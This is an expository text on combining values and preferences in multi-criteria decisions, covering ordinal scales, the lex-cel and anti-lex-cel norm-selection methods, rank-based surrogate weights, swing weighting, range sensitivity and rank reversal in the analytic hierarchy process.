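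The theorem covers rules that work for any number of grades. A town with exactly four grades could instead use a table that gives an overall grade to each of the sixteen combinations of safety and fairness. There are 4^16 such tables, more than four billion, and none of them depends on numerical codes. But someone has to judge each combination, which takes far more information than a ranking.

### What separate ordinal scales allow

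The consultant often lacks a shared scale. She may be able to rank the plans by injuries prevented and by residents' judgments of fairness, but not tell which level of one matches which level of the other. She can then relabel each scale independently, as long as she keeps its order, and almost no conclusion that depends on both scales holds under every such relabeling.

The reason is easiest to see with two values, safety and fairness, whose scales have no fixed top or bottom. Suppose plan x is safer than plan y, y is fairer than x, and a rule gives x the higher score. Stretching or squeezing each scale separately can turn the numbers for x and y into those for any other pair in which one plan is safer and the other fairer. These changes are admissible, so the rule must favour the safer plan in that pair too. Safety therefore wins every conflict with fairness, however small the gain in safety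 and however large the loss in fairness. The only alternatives are that fairness wins every conflict, or that every conflict is a tie, in which case all plans get the same score.

Marichal and Mesiar give the general result for any number of values. If the scales run over an open interval, which excludes its endpoints, the score must be either a constant or a strictly increasing or decreasing function of one value alone, even if the rule is not continuous. If the interval includes an endpoint, the same conclusion holds for continuous rules. Marichal and Mesiar call a rule that copies a single value dictatorial, and the result resembles Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings.

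Discontinuous rules can be exceptions when the scales have fixed endpoints. Suppose safety and fairness both run from 0 to 1, and everyone agrees that 0 is the worst possible level, so relabelling cannot move it. A plan's score is its safety level if its fairness is above 0, and its safety level minus 2 if its fairness is exactly 0. Every plan with no fairness then ranks below every plan with some, which amounts to a veto for fairness, and otherwise only safety counts. This ranking stays the same when each scale is relabelled separately, but the rule is discontinuous because the score jumps by 2 as soon as fairness rises above 0.

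Lexicographic comparison is also unaffected by separate relabelling, and it can use every value. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns numerical scores, because lexicographic comparison produces only an order of options. On continuous scales, no numerical score can represent that order. Plans that are equally safe can differ in fairness, so each level of safety would need its own interval of scores. These intervals could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction. But a continuous safety scale has more levels than there are fractions, because the fractions can be arranged in a list and the levels cannot. A score can therefore represent a lexicographic order only on something less than a continuum, such as a finite list of options.

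### Choosing norms for a border

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) construct a number of this kind in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. In their example, a country chooses norms for its airport border from seven candidates. One norm, n1, lets everyone cross freely and promotes free movement. The other six promote safety. Three of them require travellers to show an identity card (n2), show a passport (n3) or pass a security check (n4), and the other three require a customs form from everyone (n5), from foreigners only (n6) or from locals only (n7). The country records whether a norm promotes a value, but not how strongly.

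Some combinations are not allowed. Free crossing conflicts with all six obligations. The identity card and the passport are substitutes, so the authority can require only one of them. The form for everyone makes the two narrower forms redundant, and requiring both narrower forms would amount to requiring the form for everyone.

Suppose the authority ranks free movement above safety. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) presents an older method, which turns ranks into numbers using one of several possible formulas. The utility of a value is a small amount plus the utilities of the values immediately below it. In the 2020 comparison the small amount is 1, so safety gets 1 and free movement gets 1 + 1 = 2. A norm's utility is the sum of the utilities of the values it promotes, and the utility of a set of norms is the sum of theirs. Requiring a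 passport, a security check and a form scores 3, because each of these three norms promotes safety, while free crossing scores 2. The method therefore selects the three safety norms, although the authority ranked free movement higher.

This reversal depends partly on how the comparison is set up. In the 2018 method, a norm can also demote a value, at a rate as low as -1. In that paper's border example, every safety norm fully demotes free movement, so each scores 1 − 2 = -1 and three score -3. Free crossing promotes free movement and demotes safety, so it scores 2 − 1 = 1 and wins. The 2020 paper leaves demotion for future work. Even with demotion, if the lower-ranked norms do little harm to the top value, enough of them will outweigh it under any fixed positive weights.

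### From a ranking of values to a ranking of norm systems

The 2020 method replaces the sum with a chain of rankings. It first associates each value with the set of norms that promote it. Since free movement ranks above safety, the set {n1} ranks above the set {n2, n3, n4, n5, n6, n7}.

The next step is to rank the individual norms using a rule called *lex-cel*, short for lexicographic excellence. Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti proposed it in 2019 for ranking individuals from a ranking of groups alone. For each individual, one counts how many of the top-ranked groups contain it, then how many of the second-ranked groups, and so on. When comparing two individuals, the one with the larger count at the first rank where their counts differ is placed higher.

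Seven norms form 128 possible sets, including the empty one, but the authority's values determine a rank for only two of them. Serramia and colleagues put all the others in a last class. Each norm belongs to 64 sets. The number of these in each class, from first to last, is (1, 0, 63) for free crossing and (0, 1, 63) for each safety norm. Free crossing therefore ranks first, and the six safety norms tie for second.

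Putting 126 unranked sets into a last class doesn't affect the result. Bernardi and colleagues proved that lex-cel is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, one of which is that rearranging the worst class cannot overturn a strict preference between individuals. Their proof assumes a complete ranking of the groups. *An Extension-Based Argument-Ranking Semantics* (2024) applies lex-cel to incomplete rankings of sets of arguments and notes that the characterisation no longer holds for these rankings. *Consistencies in Social Ranking* (2026) gives a different list of conditions that only lex-cel satisfies, for rankings that may cover just some of the groups.

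Lex-cel is central to this field, according to *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026), and it always produces a transitive ranking, unlike a well-known rule based on majority comparisons. However, it ignores the size of the groups, and *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (2026) contrasts it with a rule that gives priority to members of smaller groups. If the authority ranked free movement and safety equally, all seven norms would tie under lex-cel, while the other rule would favour free crossing because it is the only norm that promotes its value.

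The last step goes from ranking norms back to ranking sets of norms, with a rule that Serramia and colleagues call *anti-lex-cel*. The set with more norms from the top class ranks higher, and if two sets tie, the number of norms from the next class decides. Free crossing alone has the counts (1, 0). A passport, a security check and a form for everyone have (0, 3), so they rank lower. Free crossing combined with an identity card and a security check would have (1, 2) and rank above both, but these norms conflict, so the best permitted set is free crossing alone.

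In a later paper, Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, prove that anti-lex-cel is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- A single norm that ranks above another also ranks above it as a one-member set.
- The names of the norms make no difference.
- If one set is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better.
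- If one set is strictly better than another, the second cannot catch up by adding norms that rank below every member of the first.

The third condition assumes that adding any candidate norm is beneficial. This is a strong assumption for border controls, where each extra check takes up travellers' time.

Counting also treats norms in the same class as interchangeable. When safety ranks first, the 2020 paper gives two solutions, each with a security check, a form for everyone and either an identity card or a passport. But replacing the form for everyone with one for foreigners only or locals only leaves the count at three, so six sets tie for first place under the paper's own rule. The method gives no basis for preferring the wider obligation, because the authority recorded only that each norm promotes safety.

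### What the 7 means

Ranking all possible sets of norms soon becomes impractical, since each extra norm doubles the number of sets. Serramia and colleagues therefore turn the problem into a linear program, in which a solver maximises a sum subject to constraints. Each norm gets a coefficient equal to 1 plus the sum of the coefficients of all norms in lower classes. The six safety norms are in the lowest class, so each gets 1. Their coefficients add up to 6, so free crossing gets 7.

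Let x1 be 1 if the authority adopts n1 and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the others. The solver maximises

7x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6 + x7.

The constraints exclude the forbidden combinations. For example, x2 + x3 ≤ 1 prevents the authority from requiring both an identity card and a passport. Free crossing scores 7 and the best permitted set of safety norms scores 3, so the solver returns {n1}.

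Serramia and colleagues prove that one set scores at least as high as another exactly when it ranks at least as high under anti-lex-cel. The score therefore shows only the order of the sets. Free crossing needs a score above 6 to outrank all the safety norms together, and any such score would rank all 128 sets the same way as 7 does. If officials added ten more candidate safety norms, the 7 would become 17, although nobody would value free movement more.

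This score ranks the options but does not measure their degree of alignment. All seven norms together would score 13, so dividing by that total gives 0.54 for free crossing and 0.23 for the three safety norms. With a coefficient of 1,000 instead of 7, the same calculation gives 0.994 and 0.003. Both pairs of numbers encode the same ranking, so neither shows that free crossing is about twice as well aligned as the safety norms, or that it is almost perfectly aligned.

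### Whether the top value should always win

Many people would object that lexicographic rules let a tiny gain in the top value outweigh any loss in lower-ranked values. A plan that prevents one minor injury in ten years would beat an equally affordable plan that is much fairer and quieter. In the border example, one norm that slightly eases movement would beat any number of effective safety measures. The older method's 3-to-2 result is a mistake only if the authority meant its ranking as an absolute priority.

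Serramia and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their rule favours a few excellent elements over many mediocre ones. Specialists in multi-criteria decision making disagree about when good performance on some criteria may compensate for bad performance on others, and additive methods allow such trade-offs. Serramia and colleagues reply that the right rule depends on the context. For example, a rule that rewards excellence suits awarding prizes and scholarships, while someone mainly concerned with avoiding incompetence would need a different rule.

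That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the consultant can't tell from a ranking of values which context applies and has to ask. If a resident says a large improvement in fairness would make up for a slightly less safe street, lexicographic comparison misrepresents her preferences, even though she ranked safety first.

If safety and fairness are measured on separate ordinal scales, the data do not show whether a gain is tiny or a loss is large. As the argument about plans x and y showed, any rule that settles conflicts from such data without appealing to fixed endpoints must favor the same value every time. A consultant who finds this unacceptable cannot get a compromise between the two values from the orders alone, but she can leave conflicts undecided, as dominance does, or collect better data.

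Ignoring small differences in the top-ranked value can make comparisons between plans circular. Suppose the consultant ranks safety above fairness but ignores any difference of fewer than ten injuries prevented. Plan P prevents none and has excellent fairness, Q prevents six and has good fairness, and R prevents twelve and has only moderate fairness. P beats Q and Q beats R on fairness, because the differences in safety are too small to count, but R beats P on safety. Sorting plans into fixed bands, such as 0 to 9 and 10 to 19 injuries prevented, avoids the circle, but preventing ten injuries instead of nine still outweighs any loss of fairness.

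### Testing every set of weights at once

A person can also rank values without giving any of them absolute priority. The consultant can then assume that an option's overall score is a weighted sum of how well it satisfies each value, even though she knows only the order of the weights. If one option scores highest under every set of weights with that order, she can recommend it without choosing a particular set.

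Take three values v1, v2 and v3, ranked in that order, and two options with these satisfactions:

A = (0.9, 0, 0)

B = (0, 1, 1).

Option A does well on the most important value, while B does slightly better than that on each of the other two. The numbers are on interval scales that share a unit but may each have their own arbitrary zero, so a difference of 0.1 is the same amount of satisfaction on every value. The minimum and maximum cannot be used here, because they compare levels across values and the zeros may not match. Lexicographic comparison picks A.

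Let w1, w2 and w3 be the weights. They respect the ranking if w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3 ≥ 0, and they sum to 1. Let d1, d2 and d3 be A's satisfaction minus B's on each value, here 0.9, -1 and -1. Any shift of a zero cancels out of these differences. Now form the cumulative differences, or partial sums:

D1 = d1

D2 = d1 + d2

D3 = d1 + d2 + d3.

The *partial-sum test* is that A scores at least as high as B under every weighting that respects the ranking if and only if none of D1, D2 and D3 is negative. To prove this, rewrite A's lead over B as

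w1d1 + w2d2 + w3d3 = (w1 − w2)D1 + (w2 − w3)D2 + w3D3.

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the two sides are equal. Because of the ranking, w1 − w2, w2 − w3 and w3 are never negative. If the partial sums are not negative either, A's lead cannot be negative.

For the other direction, suppose one of the partial sums is negative, say D2. Weights of 1/2 on v1, 1/2 on v2 and 0 on v3 respect the ranking and make A's lead D2/2, which is negative, so B wins. In general, if Dk is negative, spreading the weight equally over the top k values makes A lose. If the ranking is strict, which rules out equal and zero weights, a small enough adjustment makes the weights positive and strictly decreasing, and A still loses. The same proof works for any number of values.

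In the example, the partial sums are 0.9, -0.1 and -1.1, so A fails the test. B also fails, because its partial sums against A are -0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, and the first is negative. The ranking therefore doesn't determine which option is better. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.2. With equal weights, A scores 0.3 and B about 0.67. A wins when 0.9w1 exceeds w2 + w3, which requires w1 to be above 10/19, or about 0.53. The ranking only limits w1 to between 1/3 and 1.

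The test settles some choices that dominance leaves open. If B were (0, 0.5, 0.3), the partial sums would be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and A would win under every permitted weighting even though it is worse on two of the three values. If A passes the test and the options are not identical, A also wins the lexicographic comparison, because the first nonzero partial sum is the first nonzero difference. The converse fails. In the running example, A wins the lexicographic comparison, but B wins under many weightings that respect the same ranking.

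The test requires satisfaction of every value to be measured in the same unit. If someone recorded v1 in a unit one third as large and left the other values alone, A's satisfaction of v1 would become 2.7 and the partial sums would be 2.7, 1.7 and 0.7. A would then pass the test, although the options had not changed.

### When the ranking has gaps

People may also leave some values unranked. Some researchers represent preferences between values as pairwise comparisons, as Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) note in *Finding our common moral values*, and these can easily leave gaps. A gap means that the order of two values' weights is unknown, whereas a tie means that the weights are equal. The 2018 method of Serramia and colleagues accepts gaps but fills them by adding a random number to each value's utility, so chance can decide which of two incomparable values counts for more. The partial-sum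 test can handle gaps without randomness. The consultant adds up A's leads over B for every group of values that includes all the values ranked above any of its members, instead of only working down a single list. A wins under every permitted weighting exactly when none of these sums is negative, because every such weighting is a mixture of weightings that spread the weight equally over one group. Suppose A's leads on v1, v2 and v3 are 0.5, 0.3 and -0.6. With the full ranking, the sums are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and A wins. If v1 ranks above both other values but nobody has compared v2 with v3, the consultant must also check the group of v1 and v3, whose sum is -0.1, so the ranking no longer settles the choice. If she knows nothing about the order of the values, each value forms a group by itself, and A passes only if it is at least as good as B on every value.

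## Giving values weights and adding up their satisfaction

Ranking v1 above v2 and v2 above v3 does not settle the choice between A = (0.9, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 1), because each option wins under some of the weights that respect the ranking. An analyst who has to recommend one of them can pick a single set of weights, multiply each value's satisfaction by its weight and add the products. She can calculate the weights from the ranking with a formula or ask people for them. Both methods add information that the ranking did not contain, and in close cases that information determines which option wins.

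### Calculating weights from ranks

*Rank-sum* weights for N values are proportional to N, N − 1 and so on down to 1, which gives a ratio of 3:2:1 for three values. *Rank-reciprocal* weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. *Rank-order centroid* weights are the average of all the weightings that respect the ranking, and the value in place i receives

w(i) = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)/N.

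For three values, this is also the average of the three extreme weightings that the partial-sum test is based on: all the weight on v1, half each on v1 and v2, and a third on each value. The weight of v1 is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611.

Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, also examine *sum-reciprocal* weights, a compromise they had proposed two years earlier. This method adds (N + 1 − i)/N to 1/i for the value ranked i-th of N, then scales the results to sum to 1.

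| Formula | v1 | v2 | v3 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Sum-reciprocal | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Rank-reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

All four formulas start from the same ranking, but A wins under two of them and B under the other two. A wins when the weight on v1 is above 10/19 (about 0.526), and only two of the formulas set it that high.

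Analysts often justify the centroid formula with computer simulations. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compared three formulas and found that centroid weights identified the best option most accurately. In such simulations, the computer draws "true" weights at random and gives each formula only their order. It then draws random satisfaction scores for several options and checks whether the formula's weights select the same option as the true weights. The hit rate is the share of trials in which the two choices match.

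The result depends on how the computer draws the true weights. If every set of weights that sums to 1 is equally likely, the averages of the ordered weights equal the centroid weights, so the simulation favours that formula. The computer could instead draw a separate number between 0 and 100 for each value, then rescale them to sum to 1. For three values, the largest, middle and smallest draws average 75, 50 and 25, which is the rank-sum ratio of 3:2:1. Danielson and Ekenberg report that a 2002 study by Roberts and Goodwin, which drew weights in a similar way, ranked rank-sum first and centroid second.

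In Danielson and Ekenberg's simulations with twelve values and twelve options, centroid weights had a hit rate of 83.4 per cent under the first way of drawing weights and 73.4 per cent under the second. Sum-reciprocal weights had hit rates of 80.2 and 81.7 per cent, respectively, so Danielson and Ekenberg consider them more robust. Nobody knows which way of drawing weights better describes what people have in mind.

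Weights that people have actually given are better evidence, because the researcher doesn't have to assume a distribution. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights from real decisions. Sum-reciprocal weights came closest on average. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it did equally well on three of four measures, while centroid weights did relatively poorly. In the running example, sum-reciprocal weights put B ahead by less than 0.01, and the fixed ratio puts B ahead by 0.55 to 0.40. These results are a weak reason to choose B when the analyst knows only the ranking, because they rely on how other people tend to assign weights, and the people she is advising may be different.

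Asking how much more important one value is than the next can change which option wins. Danielson and Ekenberg let people say that a value is "slightly more", "more" or "much more" important than the next, and count these as one, two or three steps. Suppose v1 is slightly more important than v2, and v2 is much more important than v3. The sum-reciprocal formula, extended to use the steps, then gives weights of 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11, and A wins by 0.49 to 0.46. With three values and three options, the extra information raised the average hit rate from 89.2 to 93.2 per cent. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, again found the two sum-reciprocal formulas the most robust of those they tested. But the extended formula assumes that "much more" means a step three times as big as "slightly more", and people may not use the words that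 way.

### Asking for weights directly

The simplest way to obtain weights from people is a points budget, also called point allocation, in which they divide a fixed number of points among the values. In direct rating, they give each value as many points as they like, and the analyst rescales the points to sum to 1. In both methods, people assign points without being told how much the options differ on each value. A resident who gives safety 60 points may be thinking of deaths, although the plans she is comparing differ only by a few minor injuries.

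In *swing weighting*, people weight each value by how much it matters to raise it from its worst level to its best. Suppose the town's plans prevent between 0 and 10 injuries a year and reduce noise by between 0 and 5 decibels. The consultant describes an imaginary plan that prevents no injuries and leaves the noise as it is, then asks a resident whether she would rather raise safety or quiet to its best level. The resident picks safety, so that swing gets 100 points. She judges the swing in quiet to be worth half as much, so it gets 50. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67 for safety and 0.33 for quiet. Each weight is then multiplied by a satisfaction score that runs from 0 at the value's worst level to 1 at its best.

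*Trade-off questions* do not require the resident to judge what is "half as much". The consultant offers her a plan that prevents 10 injuries and does nothing about noise, and another that reduces noise by 5 decibels but prevents fewer injuries. She varies the number of injuries prevented by the second plan until the resident has no preference. Suppose this happens at 5 injuries, and each injury prevented adds the same satisfaction. Then

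w(safety) × 1 = w(safety) × 0.5 + w(quiet) × 1,

so the weight on quiet is half the weight on safety, as before. This applies the logic of conjoint measurement.

But trade-off questions are harder to answer. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, describe them as sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic. They can also produce different weights from other methods. In two experiments, Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that people's trade-off answers gave more weight to the most important attribute than their swing judgments or direct ratings did. If two careful methods disagree about one person's weights, the analyst has to doubt the second decimal place of either.

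Whether it is worth asking people for numerical judgments instead of a ranking depends partly on how much error they make. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, simulated judgments that were right on average but had random error, and found conditions in which ratio judgments led to better decisions than ranks alone.

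### A weight is an exchange rate

The resident's answers imply a rate at which she would trade safety for quiet. Preventing 10 injuries is worth 100 points to her, or 10 points per injury. Reducing noise by 5 decibels is worth 50 points, or 10 points per decibel. If satisfaction rises evenly over both ranges, she would give up one decibel of noise reduction to prevent one more injury.

Now suppose the council drops its more ambitious plans, and the remaining ones prevent between 0 and 2 injuries. The resident would still trade one injury for one decibel, but the whole range of safety is now worth 20 points to her and that of quiet is still worth 50, so the weights become 0.29 and 0.71. Safety used to be twice as important as quiet, and now quiet is two and a half times as important as safety, although the resident hasn't changed her mind. "Safety is twice as important as quiet" is therefore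 incomplete unless the ranges are stated, as in "preventing ten injuries matters twice as much as cutting noise by five decibels".

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the general rule. If a new range is worth T times as much as the old one, the analyst multiplies the weight w by T and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1:

new weight = Tw/(Tw + 1 − w).

In the town, T is 0.2 and w is 2/3, which gives 0.29. Their own example concerns flats. A tenant values a drop in rent from $300 to $280 as much as a drop in the distance to work from 15 to 5 miles. If the drop in rent covers 10 points of a 100-point satisfaction scale and the shorter commute covers 50, rent must have five times the weight of distance. If 15 and 5 miles were the worst and best distances on offer, the shorter commute would cover all 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight.

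Leaving weights out doesn't avoid the problem. Roberts recounts in *Measurement of Pollution* that in the early 1970s, some analysts measured air pollution by adding up the mass of all the pollutants and concluded that carbon monoxide made up over half of the total. This conclusion was meaningful in the technical sense because everything was in the same unit of mass. But the sum treated a gram of carbon monoxide as being as harmful as a gram of nitrogen oxides, although health-based limits allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and only 330 of nitrogen oxides. When analysts divided each mass by its limit before adding, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2 per cent.

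### Whether people adjust their weights to the range

Weights must change with the ranges, so asking people for weights works only if their answers change too. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight six attributes of flats and six of sites for a natural gas plant, and told them to take the ranges into account. The students then saw the same options with a wider or narrower range on one attribute and gave new weights. The 20 students who followed the instructions gave 40 new weights for the altered attributes. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. The required changes were small, typically between 5 and 15 per cent, so random error could have hidden some real adjustment.

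A second experiment made the change in range obvious. Students read about three cars that differed in fuel economy and in weight, and learned that the experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important. Then the fuel economy of every car doubled, from 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon to 20, 40 and 60. This doubled the range, so the ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said they should not, and five gave exactly the right answer. Another group was told to change them. Of the 21 who did so and gave usable answers, about two thirds moved the importance weights in the wrong direction.

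How much people adjust their weights when a range changes depends heavily on how they are asked. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, devised an index of this adjustment that is 0 if people ignore the change and 1 if they adjust fully. They found too little adjustment with both of the methods they tested. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their average as 0.34 and reports that Fischer's experiments also found too little, with 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that people adjust more when a question makes them compare a change in one attribute with a change in another, which a question about importance in general doesn't do.

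People may instead be giving a sensible answer to a different question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that someone who calls price important has a plausible range of prices in mind and sees no reason to revise her answer when a particular list of options covers a narrower range. This account fits a 1991 experiment by Beattie and Baron, described by Monat, in which five of six tests showed no adjustment. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not connect to anything they knew. Residents may be in a similar position when a consultant asks them about a "fairness score" from 0 to 1, because they have no everyday sense of what 0.3 means.

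Wrong weights do not always lead to wrong decisions. In the experiment with flats and gas plants, the students' weights and the correctly adjusted ones gave different best options in only 3 of 40 cases. Monat constructed a case in which the error matters. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and 0.1 each to fuel economy, performance and style. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best on everything except price. If the analyst scales each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive 3.0, because most of the weight falls on a price difference of $200. With a full adjustment for range, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But with an adjustment of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weights, the cheapest car still wins by about 5.1 to 4.9.

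Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, at the best and worst levels the person can imagine wanting to consider, instead of taking them from the current options. For televisions priced between $5,050 and $5,200, the scale might run from $4,000 to $6,000. People could then use the stable sense of importance they seem to have. Monat also questions combining fixed scales with swing weighting, arguing that this corrects for the range twice. That objection is mistaken if the analyst asks about the swing from $6,000 to $4,000, because the weight has to reflect the value of moving from one end of the scale to the other, wherever the ends are. Without such a question, the analyst can't be sure the buyer has the scale's range in mind.

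### How an extra option can reverse the order of two others

Stretching each scale to fit the options also means that the order of two options can depend on a third. Suppose the analyst gives two values equal weights, and three options have the raw scores A = (10, 4), B = (6, 9) and C = (0, 0). (A and B here are not those of the running example.) She rescales each value so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages each option's rescaled scores. She repeats the procedure when someone proposes a fourth option, D = (0, 20).

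| Option | Raw scores | Rescaled without D | Average | Rescaled with D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 4) | (1, 0.44) | 0.72 | (1, 0.20) | 0.60 |
| B | (6, 9) | (0.60, 1) | 0.80 | (0.60, 0.45) | 0.53 |
| C | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 20) | – | – | (0, 1) | 0.50 |

B leads A by 0.80 to 0.72 before D is added. Adding D puts A ahead of B by 0.60 to 0.53, even though nothing about A or B has changed and D doesn't win.

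Although the weights stay equal, including D changes the exchange rate between the two values. Without D, 10 raw points on the first value are worth 9 on the second. A's 4-point lead on the first value is therefore worth 3.6 points on the second, where B leads by 5, so B wins. With D, 10 points on the first value are worth 20 on the second, so A's lead is worth 8 points, which outweighs B's 5.

If the analyst meant to keep the original exchange rate, she should have adjusted the weights when D was added. The range of the second value grew from 9 to 20, so its weight must be multiplied by 20/9. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then changes them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.31 and 0.69. B beats A by 0.50 to 0.45, the same ratio as before. D comes first with 0.69, whereas equal weights on the wider range had put it third.

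Removing an option can also change the ranking. If the analyst drops C, which is the worst on both values, A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0, 1) and they tie at 0.50. Any two options that are each better on one value will tie in this way, even if one option's advantage is much larger than the other's. Fixing the ends of the scale prevents all these reversals, because adding or removing an option no longer moves the ends.

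Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also prevents some of them. The raw products are 40 for A and 54 for B, and measuring a value in a different unit multiplies both products by the same factor, so B stays ahead of A. Roberts therefore recommends comparing geometric means when each score is on a ratio scale with its own unit. The review of *On the possible merging functions* (1989) reports that the arithmetic mean is the only acceptable way to combine numerical judgments under many sets of conditions, and that the geometric mean is the only acceptable way under even more.

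Multiplying scores, though, requires each scale to have a non-arbitrary zero. Adding 4 to every score on the second value changes the products to 80 and 78, which puts A ahead. With the original zeros, D's product is 0 despite its excellent score on the second value, so D ties with C, which has no merits. Ranking them equally may be right if a score of 0 means that a norm abolishes a basic freedom, but it is absurd if 0 only marks the worst plan submitted this year.

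### The analytic hierarchy process

The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), a widely used method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, derives weights by comparing values two at a time. A person rates how many times as important one value is as another, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose a resident says that safety is twice as important as fairness, and fairness three times as important as quiet. To be consistent, she should also say that safety is six times as important as quiet. The weights would then be 0.6 for safety, 0.3 for fairness and 0.1 for quiet.

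If she says four times instead, no weights match all three answers. AHP arranges the ratios in a table and takes its principal eigenvector, a set of weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the table. Here the weights are 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, defend using the eigenvector because it takes account of indirect comparisons, such as comparing safety with quiet through fairness. They consider some inconsistency a normal part of judgment.

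AHP can compare the options in the same way, one value at a time. In its original form, the options' scores on each value must then sum to 1, so adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose safety and fairness have equal weights. The council judges a plan for speed cameras three times as good on safety as a plan for new crossings, and the crossings four times as good on fairness. The cameras score 0.75 on safety and 0.20 on fairness, an average of 0.475, and the crossings win with 0.525. Then a second contractor submits an identical plan for crossings. The cameras now score 0.60 on safety and 0.11 on fairness, while each crossing plan scores 0.20 and 0.44. The cameras win with an average of 0.36, against 0.32 for each crossing plan.

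In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) calls the rankings that AHP produces arbitrary. He traces the problem to an assumption made in nearly all published applications, that people can set the weights of the values independently of the options below them in the hierarchy. This is the same problem as the one with exchange rates. Adding the duplicate plan changed the sum by which AHP divides the fairness scores, which changed how much a given amount of fairness was worth, but the weights stayed at one half each. Dyer proposes to solve this by combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, which ties the weights to the ranges.

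Saaty (1990) replied in the same issue of the journal with *An Exposition of the AHP*, and his 2009 paper with Vargas and Whitaker collects the main answers. One answer is that people's rankings sometimes should reverse. For example, a woman in a small town slightly prefers one of two hats, but then the shop assistant finds a second copy of it. She may now buy the other hat because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one. Saaty and colleagues also offer an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score instead of by the sum of the scores. In this mode, the crossings beat the cameras by 0.67 to 0.63 with or without the duplicate. If an option added later exceeds the old best, the analyst gives it a score above 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

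The hat story shows that a reversal can be reasonable, but only for someone who cares about being unique. The council has no such concern about contractors, yet the original mode still reverses its ranking. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals do not by themselves invalidate the method, but that its users must identify the situations it suits. The ideal mode with a frozen best score is an improvement because it stops later options from changing the exchange rate.

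It leaves open whether the exchange rate was right. Saaty and colleagues complain that the weights in utility theory are "not really importance weights but scaling constants", and hold that some values are important independently of any particular options. The experiments on ranges suggest that many people think so too. But once an analyst multiplies these weights by satisfaction scores and adds the results, they act as scaling constants, whatever the resident meant by them. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) tested a version of AHP in which people evaluate the options before the values, which was meant to make them attend to the ranges. Their weights were still significantly less sensitive to the ranges than swing or trade-off weights.

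### When a weighted sum is justified

No set of weights can make a weighted sum represent a person's preferences unless those preferences have the form of a sum. The main requirement is *preferential independence*: when all the options she is comparing have the same levels of some values, those levels must not affect how she trades the other values against each other.

Consider a town that judges its plans by safety, access by car and access by bus. Plan X has high safety and poor car access, and plan Y has the reverse. With a good bus service, residents prefer X, since they can leave the car at home. Without one they prefer Y, because they would otherwise have no way to get to work. In a weighted sum, the lead of X over Y is

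w(safety) × [safety of X − safety of Y] + w(car) × [car access of X − car access of Y].

The bus service is the same under both plans, so its term cancels. The formula therefore ranks the plans the same way with or without buses, and no choice of weights can represent what the residents want. The consultant can often fix this by redefining the values. If she replaces the two kinds of access with a single value, ease of getting around by any means, residents may be willing to trade it against safety at a stable rate.

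If at least three values matter, their levels vary continuously, and every group of values passes this test, then by a standard theorem some sum of functions, one for each value, represents the person's preferences. With only two values, the consultant needs the stronger double cancellation condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these functions are the ones she measured. Her satisfaction scores have to be on an interval scale of *worth*, on which equal steps matter equally, and even a physical quantity with well-defined units may not provide one.

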